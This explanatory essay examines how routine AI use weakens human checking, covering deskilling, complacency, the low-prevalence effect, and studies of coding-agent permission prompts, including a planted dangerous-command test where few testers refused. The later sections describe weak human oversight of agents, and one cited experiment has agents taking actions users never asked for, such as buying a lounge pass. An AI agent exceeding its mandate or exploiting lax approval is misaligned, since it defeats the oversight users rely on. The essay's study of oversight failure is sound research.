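# How routine reliance on AI wears down expert checking and can stop trainees from becoming experts

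## Judging AI output without learning whether it was right

People who use AI at work often act on its output and never learn whether it was right. Suppose an emergency doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient with a cough and a slight fever. Software marks the image as normal, and the doctor looks at it, agrees, and sends the patient home. If he has early pneumonia, he may recover without treatment, see his family doctor two days later, or go to another hospital when he gets worse. In each case the emergency doctor hears nothing, and as far as she can tell the software was right again.

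She lacks outcome feedback, meaning she doesn't learn afterwards whether an AI output, or a decision based on it, was right. Without it, her main protection against a wrong reading is her own ability to read an X-ray. That protection could weaken in three ways. Experienced users may check less as accepting the AI's output becomes a habit, professionals may lose skill after working with AI for some time, and trainees who learn with AI may never build the skill.

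### Why the outcome often stays unknown

Sometimes nobody establishes the right answer. A manager who asks an AI system to summarise a sixty-page contract does so to avoid reading it, and no one will compare the summary with the contract unless a dispute arises. In other work the answer comes late. A tumour that a screening programme misses may take years to cause symptoms, and a fault in AI-written code may surface months after a programmer accepted the code. By then the programmer has accepted many other outputs and may not remember whether the AI wrote the faulty code.

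The feedback that does arrive is a skewed sample. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, emergency clinicians said that they often hear about a patient only if he is a "bounce back", someone who returns and needs admission. They also look up the records of patients they are curious or worried about. Bounce-backs reveal some of the illnesses a doctor missed but not her needless treatments, because a patient who takes antibiotics for a pneumonia he never had gets better, and his recovery looks like a success. A doctor who looks up records can still miss the wrong readings she most needs to hear about, since a reading that raised no doubt gives her no reason to open the file.

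Some decisions also keep people from seeing evidence that the decision was wrong. An employer who follows an AI ranking and turns an applicant down never sees how she would have done the job.

People who don't see outcomes cannot know whether following the AI's advice is helping or hurting them over time. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) makes this point about participants in experiments. Without outcomes, people have no direct way to learn how often the system is wrong, and therefore how closely to watch it.

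### How knowledge of the field fills part of the gap

Someone who knows the subject can judge an output without waiting for the outcome, because she can produce her own answer and compare the two. It matters that her own answer comes first. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) describes a clinician's first attempt at a case as the point where judgment starts to form, and warns that learners who skip it move "from creating to comparing". Without an answer of their own, those learners can judge little by comparing.

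Much expert judgment is less deliberate than this. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) describes how medical training turns disease categories from explicit statements into habits of perception, which direct a doctor's attention before she starts analysing. A radiologist who sees the label "normal" beside an image with a faint shadow behind the heart may sense that the two do not fit before she can say why. She also knows where errors tend to occur. The heart hides part of the lung on a frontal X-ray, so she looks there even when the software reports nothing. Similarly, a tax adviser gives most of her attention to the paragraph on a rule that changed last year.

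Research on how people take advice gives some support to the idea that people can use their own knowledge to judge advice when they get no feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point to earlier work, mostly on human advisers, in which people sometimes adjusted to an adviser's quality without being told the right answers, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much less accurate than their own. It is easy to notice that an adviser is bad if you know much more than they do, but much harder if they are about as good as you are, or better.

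When a radiologist disagrees with an AI, she has good reason to look again, but the disagreement does not show which of them is right. Suppose the question is whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. The AI is wrong on 5% of images, a radiologist reading alone is wrong on 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 images, the AI gets 50 wrong, and the radiologist disagrees with it on 45 of those. She also disagrees on 95 of the 950 images that the AI read correctly, because she misreads them. The AI is therefore wrong in only 45 of their 140 disagreements, or about a third.

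She could even try to work out the AI's error rate from how often she disagrees with it. Write *D* for the share of images on which they disagree, *a* for her own accuracy and *p* for the AI's error rate. Then

*D* = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*),

which rearranges to

*p* = (*D* − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1).

With *D* at 14% and *a* at 90%, this gives the AI's correct error rate of 5%. But she has to know *a*, her own accuracy. If she believes it is 95%, the same disagreements imply that the AI is wrong on 10% of images. If she believes it is 86%, they imply that the AI is never wrong. To learn her accuracy, she would need the outcome feedback she lacks. This is the main reason domain knowledge only partly replaces feedback.

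It is also optimistic to assume that the radiologist and the software make unrelated mistakes. If both misread the same faint shadows, their agreement on those images is very weak evidence that they are right. Her accuracy also varies. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) stresses that the same clinician reasons better or worse depending on how unfamiliar the case is, how heavy the workload is and how tired she is. A radiologist who averages 90% may be much less accurate on unusual cases at the end of a night shift.

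An AI system's explanations of its answers may not make up for all this. According to Greengrass, an explanation that the system generates is another output someone must evaluate, and fluent wording is no evidence that it is correct.

### Checking, complacency and bias

Checking is any effort to find out whether an AI output is right before relying on it. For example, a lawyer checks an AI-drafted brief by opening a judgment it cites to see whether the judgment supports the point. The effort may be a glance or an hour's work, and it may not succeed.

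Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants. A pilot is complacent, for example, if he checks the autopilot's altitude reading every ten minutes when its faults are frequent enough to warrant checking every two. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe assessing complacency by comparing how often people monitor with how often they ideally would. They find it somewhat circular to infer complacency only after an operator has missed an error, as some researchers have proposed, because that defines the behaviour partly by its supposed result. Under the comparison, a person who seldom checks is not necessarily complacent. If errors are rare and do little harm, and checks take a lot of effort, checking seldom may be the right policy. A complacent person may also miss no errors because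 none occurred.

People show automation bias when they follow a system's wrong advice, or miss something it failed to flag, because they rely on it. Mosier and colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet* reproduces, describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A doctor makes what they call an omission error if she prescribes two drugs that interact dangerously because the prescribing software raised no alert, and a commission error if she drops a suitable drug because of a false alert. In an omission error, there seems to be nothing to check, because silence from the software does not look like advice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people seem most likely to stop looking for further evidence when a machine advises that a case is normal.

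Complacency concerns how closely a person monitors an automated system, and automation bias concerns the mistakes that come from relying on it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, treats them as different manifestations of the same underlying phenomena, in which attention plays a central role. But automation bias can occur without complacency. A radiologist may study an image carefully and still abandon a correct reading because the AI disagrees.

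### Losing a skill, never building it, and learning it wrong

The remaining terms concern what a person can do. The simplest measure is unaided performance, which is how well someone does the task without AI. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) distinguishes three ways reliance on AI could damage this performance.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had. For example, a programmer who used to trace memory faults by hand might leave them to an AI assistant for two years and then find that she can no longer trace them herself.

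Never-skilling is the failure to build a skill during training because AI did the work that would have built it. A junior doctor who has always seen the AI's list of possible diagnoses before thinking of any may be unable to draw up such a list alone. BMJ compares this to learning to drive with the autopilot always on.

Mis-skilling is learning an AI system's errors as if they were correct. Suppose a trainee reads X-rays beside software that regularly mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung. If no one corrects her, she may learn to make the same mistake. This is particularly bad for checking because her own answer will tend to match the AI's on the images where the AI is wrong, so comparing the two will no longer reveal the error.

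### Three separate claims

Three quantities help to keep the worries apart. The error rate, *p*, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The checking rate, *v*, is the share of outputs that a person checks. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that a check finds the error when the output is wrong. An error comes to light only if the person checks that output and the check works, so

share of errors that the person catches = *v* × *d*,

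and the share of all outputs that are wrong and slip through is *p* × (1 − *v* × *d*). This assumes that wrong outputs are as likely to get a check as right ones. An expert who knows where errors lie will do better than that, and for her *v* should be the checking rate among the wrong outputs.

The table follows 1,000 outputs of which 40 are wrong, so that *p* is 4%. The numbers are only an illustration.

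| Situation | *v* | *d* | Share of errors caught | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person who checks half the outputs | 50% | 80% | 40% | 24 |
| The same person checks half as often | 25% | 80% | 20% | 32 |
| She checks as before, but detects half as well | 50% | 40% | 20% | 32 |
| Both changes together | 25% | 40% | 10% | 36 |

The habit claim is that *v* falls as people gain experience with a system. The deskilling claim is that *d* falls in people who once had the skill. The never-skilling claim is that *d* stays low from the start because the trainee never acquired the skill to check well. A trainee with a *d* of 40% would be in the third row of the table without ever having been in the first.

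The people in the second and third rows both miss 32 errors. A hospital that counted only missed errors could not tell whether its doctors were checking less or had become less able to spot errors, and the right response depends on which it is. Persuading the person in the second row to check everything would let her catch 80% of errors, but the person in the third row would catch at most 40% even if she checked everything.

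A low *d* also makes the AI appear more reliable. Without outcome feedback, a person knows only about the errors she finds, which turn up in a share *p* × *d* of her checks. In the example, that is 3.2% of checks for the skilled person and 1.6% for the one who detects half as well. The AI therefore appears to make half as many errors to the less skilled person, even though its actual error rate is the same for both.

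Showing that habit lowers *v* requires tracking how often the same people check over time and confirming that the AI did not improve in the meantime, since checking a better system less may be sensible. Evidence for deskilling has to come from people who were shown to have the skill, by comparing their unaided performance before and after a period of AI use, ideally alongside a group that didn't use AI. Trainees have no earlier skill to measure, so a test of never-skilling has to compare the unaided performance of people who learned with AI and similar people who learned without it. Unaided performance is still not the same as *d*. Someone may read X-rays well alone and still defer to a wrong label on the screen, so whether skill leads to catching errors has to be shown separately.

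The three claims overlap somewhat. In *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026), the medical AI researcher Nan Liu and his team count not knowing when to trust or verify an output as part of never-skilling, and that would affect both which outputs a trainee checks and how well she checks them. But any of the three claims could be true while the others are false. A pilot with excellent manual skills may have stopped looking at the instruments, and a conscientious trainee may check every output and still miss most of the errors.

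## Why people check less as they gain experience

Checking takes time, so even a careful person may have good reason not to check everything. Write *L* for the loss that a caught error saves and *c* for the cost of a check. A check turns up an error with probability *p* × *d*, the error rate times the detection rate. Checking therefore pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a bookkeeper uses AI to enter invoices. The AI gets 4% of the entries wrong, and she catches three quarters of the wrong entries she checks. Each error she misses adds 60 minutes of work at the end of the quarter, and checking an entry takes 1.5 minutes. On average, a check saves her 0.04 × 0.75 × 60 = 1.8 minutes and takes 1.5, so she should check.

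If the AI improved until it got only 3% of entries wrong, the same check would save 1.35 minutes and she should stop.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a more detailed version of this rule. In its model, catching an error is worth less if redoing the task takes a lot of work or if the worker may get it wrong again. The paper also shows that tiny differences in checking ability can produce very different behaviour. In the bookkeeper example, someone who spots 63% of wrong entries should check every entry, while someone who spots 62% should check none.

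Whether checking is worthwhile for the bookkeeper also depends on who bears the loss. If a colleague does half of her repairs, a missed error takes only 30 minutes of her time, and a check saves her 0.9 minutes on average. She then has good reason to stop checking, although her employer would still gain if she continued. Huang and colleagues show that when workers' and firms' incentives differ in this way, AI can make a firm worse off even if its workers are perfectly rational.

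People's own accounts fit the rule fairly well. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of chatbot users, 38% said they always verify the chatbot's answers, 51% said they verify selectively, and 11% said they never do. One participant reported being more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more and when the answer seemed illogical. But these are reports of what people think they do, and they give little evidence of whether the same people check less after a year.

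### How missing feedback misleads a careful user

The bookkeeper knows only about the errors she finds. If she checks every entry, she finds errors in 3% of them. Suppose she takes 3% as the AI's error rate and also remembers that her checks catch only 75% of errors. She then values a check at 0.03 × 0.75 × 60 = 1.35 minutes and stops checking.

The bookkeeper allowed for her missed errors twice. The 3% already excludes them, so she should have multiplied it only by 60 minutes, which gives 1.8 minutes. A user who wrongly believed that her own checks were perfect would have got the right answer. Once the bookkeeper stops checking, she finds no more errors, so she gets no further evidence that her estimate was too low.

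Someone who reasons correctly about when to check can still stop too early through bad luck. If checks turn up an error 3% of the time, the chance of finding none in 50 checks is about 22%. A user who sees such a run may reasonably conclude that the AI is better than it is and stop checking, so she won't see the results that would correct her. If she had overestimated the error rate, she would have kept checking and found her mistake. Because underestimates therefore tend to last longer than overestimates, a group of users can drift towards too little checking even if their estimates were right on average at first.

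Users can also go wrong by counting unchecked outputs as correct. Suppose a user starts out believing that the AI is wrong about 10% of the time, and holds this belief about as firmly as if she had seen ten outputs, one of them wrong. Statisticians write this as a Beta(1, 9) distribution. Under Bayes' rule, each new output she counts changes her estimate as follows:

estimated *p* = (1 + errors seen) / (10 + outputs counted).

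She uses 40 outputs, checks 10 of them, and notices no errors. If her checks were perfect, counting those 10 as correct lowers her estimate to 1/20, or 5%. Counting all 40 as correct would lower it to 1/50, or 2%, but the 30 she didn't check are no evidence about the error rate unless their errors would have come to light anyway.

The difference can determine whether she keeps checking. If checks are perfect, then using the bookkeeper's figures, a check is worth 1.2 minutes at an error rate of 2% and 3 minutes at 5%. She stops checking at 2%, even though her evidence supports continuing.

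Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, uses essentially the same formula. Perceived reliability is a weighted average of what people were told about an assistant and the share of its answers they have seen to be correct. People check less as perceived reliability rises. In Trattner's setting, a correct explanation follows every answer, so people can justifiably count them all. Without that feedback, the same formula can raise trust based on answers that nobody checked. Trattner presents a theory and simulations but no data from people. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), another simulation, lists how trust changes after verified and unverified outputs as one of the quantities researchers still need to estimate.

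*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a standard statistical result to estimate how many checks would justify stopping. Checking is no longer worthwhile when the error rate is below a certain threshold. To be 95% confident that it is, the number of error-free checks a person needs is about 3 divided by the threshold. For the user with perfect checks, the threshold is 2.5%, so she would need about 120 error-free checks, and she had 10. She may not need to be 95% sure about invoices, but ten checks are still very few.

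Lijo also argues that trusting an AI too much is worse than trusting it too little. In his model, people choose how long to look for errors, and they find more the longer they look. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, a person who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does can lose 33.5 minutes per task, counting the later harm from missed errors. Someone who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7. Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer. When he understated the drafts' error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The test shows that a wrong belief about the error rate can be enough to reduce checking, though it is not direct evidence about people.

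### Habit

The decision rule describes someone who weighs the time and effort of each check against its benefits. With a habit, the situation triggers the behaviour without this weighing. For example, a programmer who approves an AI agent's actions with the same key press hundreds of times may start to press the key as soon as a request appears. Even if skipping the check made sense at first, the habit can continue after it stops making sense. If the agent moves from editing test files to deleting customer records, he may still press the key just as fast.

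There is some evidence that people follow a fixed policy on checking. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with the help of a conversational agent and could consult other sources. Most of them consulted other sources on all six questions (82 people) or on none (63). If they had weighed each question separately, more of them would probably have checked some answers and skipped others. But the six questions may have seemed equally important to them, and a policy that people bring to an experiment may not be a habit they formed by using AI.

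A fixed policy of checking can also protect people. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that checking a chatbot's answers may be a routine that doesn't depend on how much a person trusts it. A lawyer who opens every cited judgment because she always does so will keep finding false citations even after she comes to trust the system. Because habit formation predicts that people will keep doing what they have been doing, it explains a fall in checking only if something else, such as a deadline or a long run of correct outputs, first made them skip checks.

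Some people are willing to skip checks almost from the start. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 63 people who had briefly used a system for reviewing research literature whether they would accept its summaries and reports without additional checking, and 22 said yes. Those who expected to save more time were somewhat more willing (a correlation of 0.30). This fits the decision rule, since people who value the time highly give up more by checking. Because some people are willing to skip checks so early, a low checking rate after a year may not result from that year's experience.

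People may also check less because their colleagues do. In the simulations in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, people who see others use AI output without verifying it come to verify less themselves. Making checks easier does not solve this on its own in the model, because people are still influenced by what others do.

### Fatigue over a session

People also find it hard to keep watching for something that seldom happens. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes a long line of research in which people became worse at detecting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they spent on the task. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. It could affect someone watching a car drive itself or monitoring live captions for mistakes.

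People can come to check less without changing what they believe about the system. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that people's minds wandered while they supervised automation, however reliable it was. If so, telling a tired supervisor that the system makes many errors may not keep her attentive.

In the classic vigilance experiments, the signal appeared briefly, and anyone who looked away at the wrong moment missed it. In most work with AI text or images, the material stays available. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in front of the expert until she chooses to move on, and the same is true of a draft contract. Because a tired reader can still reread a contract, the vigilance experiments probably overstate how much she would unavoidably miss, though tiredness may make her less willing to reread it.

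Fatigue also cannot by itself explain why someone checks less this month than last month. After a night's rest, she should check about as much as she did at the start of the previous day. If her checking rate keeps falling from one Monday morning to the next, something other than fatigue must be causing the decline.

### Missing errors because they are rare

As an AI system improves, its errors get rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things even when they look for them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and it has proved hard to reduce.

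Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, use signal detection theory to explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In this theory, people may miss a target because they can't tell targets from other things (low sensitivity) or because they require a lot of evidence before they say a target is there (a strict criterion). Studies have consistently found that rarity mainly makes the criterion stricter. In some experiments, miss rates rise from about 10% to 30–40%, while people remain about as able to tell targets from other things. People may also stop searching sooner.

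When AI errors are rare, the detection rate *d* falls but the checking rate *v* does not change. A radiologist can open every image that the AI marked as normal and still miss a larger share of its errors than she would if errors were common. Her skill is intact, though the fall in *d* looks like deskilling.

A stricter criterion can be sensible when the AI rarely makes errors. Suppose a faint mark is ten times as common on images that the AI misread as on images that it read correctly. If the AI misreads half of all images, an image with the mark has a 91% chance of being misread. If it misreads 1%, the chance is only 9%. It may be right to ignore a 9% chance of error when checking invoices, where a false alarm wastes as much time as an error. In cancer screening, the same chance justifies a second look because missing a tumour is so much worse than looking again.

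Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments suggesting that feedback can make people more likely to miss rare targets. In a road-hazard task, people missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. When novices and experts searched for blast cells, a type of immature blood cell, rarity made both groups' criteria for reporting one stricter with feedback but did not significantly change them without it. This is probably because, after hundreds of confirmed "nothing there" answers, people learn that targets are rare and expect to find nothing.

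AI users who never see outcomes may therefore escape part of the low-prevalence effect, but probably not all of it. Researchers comparing two similar baggage studies found that the effect was stronger with feedback but still occurred without it. *The message matters* also cites research on expert mammographers that identified rarity as a cause of missed cancers in a clinical setting, where feedback is usually late or absent. Nearly all of this evidence comes from searching images, so it is unclear how far it applies to spotting a false sentence in a report.

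### Complacency under reliable automation

The classic experiments on complacency come from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed low or stayed high for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

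After about 20 minutes of working with automation, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. Fatigue alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been working for the same length of time. People seem to have stopped watching closely when reliability stayed constant and remained alert when it changed.

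In the other experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found more generally that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. By this account, a lawyer who glances at AI-drafted clauses between phone calls is at much greater risk of complacency than one who has set aside the afternoon to review them.

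But the 1993 experiments measured how well people detected failures, not whether they watched less closely than they should have. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to settle this by calculating how often people in such a simulation should look at each task. It applied the model to earlier data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor inefficiently. However, they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that growing complacency caused their poor performance. They may have started with a bad way of dividing their attention and slowly improved it.

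In both studies, students used an unfamiliar simulator for a short time rather than a familiar tool for months. The results make it plausible that reliable AI leads busy people to watch it less closely, but they don't show how much of this drop in attention is a mistake.

### What happens after people meet a failure

If people check less when they haven't seen an aid make errors, they should check more after seeing one. Trattner cites an experiment by Bahner and colleagues (2008), in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard that it could fail. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" may therefore increase checking less than a single mistake that wastes a user's afternoon.

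Searches for rare targets show a similar effect. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people completed a short block with many targets and feedback, then a long block with few targets and no feedback. In the long block, they were more willing to report a target than they otherwise would have been. This finding is part of the case for planting errors to keep people alert.

A single noticed error should change a user's estimate of the AI's error rate less when it follows a longer run of apparently correct outputs. The user who started from Beta(1, 9) counts every output as correct unless she notices an error. If she notices that the 41st output is wrong, her estimate rises from 2% to about 3.9%, which is enough to make her start checking again in the example above. If she notices her first error after 400 outputs, her estimate rises from about 0.24% to 0.49%, and she carries on without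 checking. People may react more strongly than this formula implies, since *Verification Without Distrust* cites findings that recent, salient errors influence reliance more than stable attitudes do.

A single failure changes how people behave, so researchers can observe each person's response to a first failure only once. An experiment that averages over many failures would partly measure how people check once they have reason to worry. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied how participants responded to a first failure after repeatedly seeing the automation work correctly. They compared failures in which the automation gave wrong advice with failures in which it gave none.

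### Telling justified reductions from erosion

Experienced users may check less because they have learned where checks are useful. Suppose that 200 of the bookkeeper's 1,000 entries are foreign invoices, and that these contain 30 of the 40 errors. At first she checks every entry, which takes 1,500 minutes and saves 1,800, because she catches 30 errors across all the entries. Later she checks only the foreign invoices, which takes 300 minutes and saves 1,350, because she catches 22 or 23 errors. Her checking rate has fallen from 100% to 20% and she misses more errors, but her net saving has risen by 750 minutes. A lower checking rate or a rise in missed errors therefore doesn't prove that a user's checking has eroded.

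To tell the difference, researchers would need to log which outputs each person checks over months, along with the type of output and what was at stake. Someone independent would need to audit a random sample of the outputs, including those the person accepted unchecked. The researchers would also need to measure how many errors the person's checks catch, how long the checks take and how much harm a missed error does. They could then compare the person's checking rate for each type of output with the rate the decision rule gives.

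The causes of a fall in checking would also leave different traces in such data.

| Cause | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| The AI improved | Audits find fewer errors before she cuts back, and she checks more again if the AI gets worse |
| She learned where errors occur | She checks less where audits find few errors and keeps checking where they find many |
| She misjudged the error rate | Her estimate is below the audited rate, and she checks more once someone tells her the true rate |
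| Habit | She knows that the stakes or the error rate have risen and still checks no more than before |
| Fatigue | She checks less as a session goes on and recovers after a rest |
| Rarity of errors | She checks as often but catches a smaller share of errors, and catches more when errors become common |
| Competing tasks | She monitors more closely when the other tasks go away |

Several causes can operate at once, so researchers would learn more by changing one thing at a time than by only observing users. They could raise the stakes for a random half of users and see who starts checking again. They would also have to ask whose losses count in the decision to check. A bookkeeper who stops checking because a colleague has to deal with the consequences of her mistakes is following the decision rule correctly, and better information about the AI's error rate would give her no reason to start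 again.

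## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can take actions as well as answer questions. A coding agent, for example, can edit files, run commands and send data to other services. Before it takes one of these actions, it may show the programmer a permission prompt, a message that displays the proposed action and requests approval. If the agent proposes a command that deletes a folder of old test results, the programmer can approve it, refuse it, or allow the agent to run commands of that kind without asking again.

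Permission prompts let researchers observe checking unusually directly. An agent's log can record every request, the user's answer and how many requests came before it, whereas a hospital's records don't show how hard a doctor looked at an X-ray before she agreed with the software. A user who has switched on automatic approval doesn't check actions before they run, so his checking rate *v* at that stage is zero. A user who clicks "approve" himself may not have read the command, so the share of actions he approves by hand is an upper limit on the share he checks in advance.

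Users who read every prompt may still learn little from them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run, so a user who checks the request is still unlikely to detect a problem.

### What changes as users gain experience

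*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how people's use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, varies with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

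Anthropic argues that the rise in automatic approval reflects a change in how users supervise rather than a fall in checking. New users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. For example, a programmer might let the agent edit twenty files without approving each edit, but watch the changes as they appear and stop it when it starts to alter the payment code.

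The extra interruptions are weaker evidence of watchfulness than they seem. A user who approves actions by hand can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once he switches to automatic approval, he has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action, so he may interrupt more often while stopping fewer bad actions. Each turn may also contain more actions because the agent no longer waits for him, which gives him more chances to interrupt.

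This switch probably does not explain the whole increase. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the interruption rate under each type of approval stays the same as users gain experience, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns as automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns under automatic approval and only 1% when approving by hand. A gap that large seems unlikely. Experienced users may also watch more closely, or they may give the agent harder tasks that need more human input, a possibility that Anthropic also raises.

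Many interruptions have little to do with errors. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a press report on the study, stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often, even though they give the agent much more freedom.

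It is also unclear how much individual users changed. The data on automatic approval come from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone in this group who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February 2026 averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have liked automatic approval from the start, while more cautious people may have used the agent less or stopped using it.

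The default setting could produce a similar pattern. Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. In the data, a programmer who always wanted automatic approval but took a month to find the option would look like someone who had gradually become less careful.

The agent may also have needed less supervision as it improved. When Anthropic's staff used it, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

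### What programmers say they do

Programmers' accounts support both interpretations. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. About a third of those who answered the questions on permission prompts said they had become less careful about them over time. Almost half reported reading requests carefully, a third skimming them, and a fifth approving them by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

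But 69% also said that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and 77% said that they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. Like the bookkeeper who checks only foreign invoices, these programmers may have learned where checking is most useful. However, as Salerno and colleagues note, people probably under-report their own carelessness. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a much smaller study, found that only 3 of its 16 participants read prompts carefully, and that 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts go away.

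### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. It notes that, by contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

We can't tell from the 97% approval rate alone how carefully people check commands, because most commands are probably harmless. If one command in a hundred deserved a refusal, someone who judged every command perfectly would approve 99%. The comparison with plans doesn't settle the question either, because a programmer may reject a safe plan to solve the problem another way, but seldom has reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder. The figure also leaves out actions that never led to a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in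 a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

To find out whether people read permission prompts, one has to know how many bad commands they approve. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

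Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These figures depend on both how many testers read the command and how many of those readers recognised the danger. If 90% of readers recognised it, only about 15% of testers read the command, compared with about 27% if half of readers did. The 15% estimate is more plausible because the command was clearly dangerous, but the experiment cannot show how many testers read it and missed the danger.

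The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester met only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Suppose that a fifth of testers read every prompt and catch 65% of dangerous commands, while the rest click through and catch 5%. Early in the session, the group catches 17%. If the careful readers work so slowly that none of them reaches the fiftieth prompt, the catch rate at that point is 5%, even though nobody became less careful. Real testers probably don't divide so neatly, and some of the decline may well be due to fatigue or habit. Researchers could test this by giving each tester several planted commands at random points, although a tester who spotted one might then look out for more.

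Even if the same people became less careful, the change happened within one session, so the result doesn't show what happens to someone who uses an agent for a year.

The testers also had less to lose than most programmers, because they worked in an environment that the study provided, where a destructive command threatened none of their own files or customers. In the decision rule, their loss from a missed error was close to zero, so reading every prompt may not have been worth their time. However, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a subtle one. Programmers working on their own projects might therefore catch either more or fewer dangerous commands.

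Anthropic also had a stake in the result. It published the study to explain why an automated reviewer would replace most prompts by default, and low human catch rates supported that decision. That is no reason to think the count is wrong, but the company chose the task, the planted command and the conditions. An independent replication on programmers' own projects would be much more convincing.

People did far better in an independent experiment under different conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to approve or deny each of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for, and the group blocked 59.6% of them.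 One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed and may have found helpful. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68%.

Yan's participants weren't protecting their own money or data either, so the lack of personal stakes cannot alone explain why Anthropic's testers caught so little. But they read plain-language descriptions and answered only 18 prompts, and unwanted actions were common. Anthropic's testers saw technical commands, some answered more than 50 prompts, and only one unwanted action was planted. The low-prevalence effect could therefore account for part of the gap, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most.

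### Reviewing code that AI has written

Programmers can also check an agent's work after it has finished. In many teams, a programmer submits changes as a pull request, which colleagues can review before the changes are added to the shared code. The records show who reviewed the request and whether they commented or only approved it.

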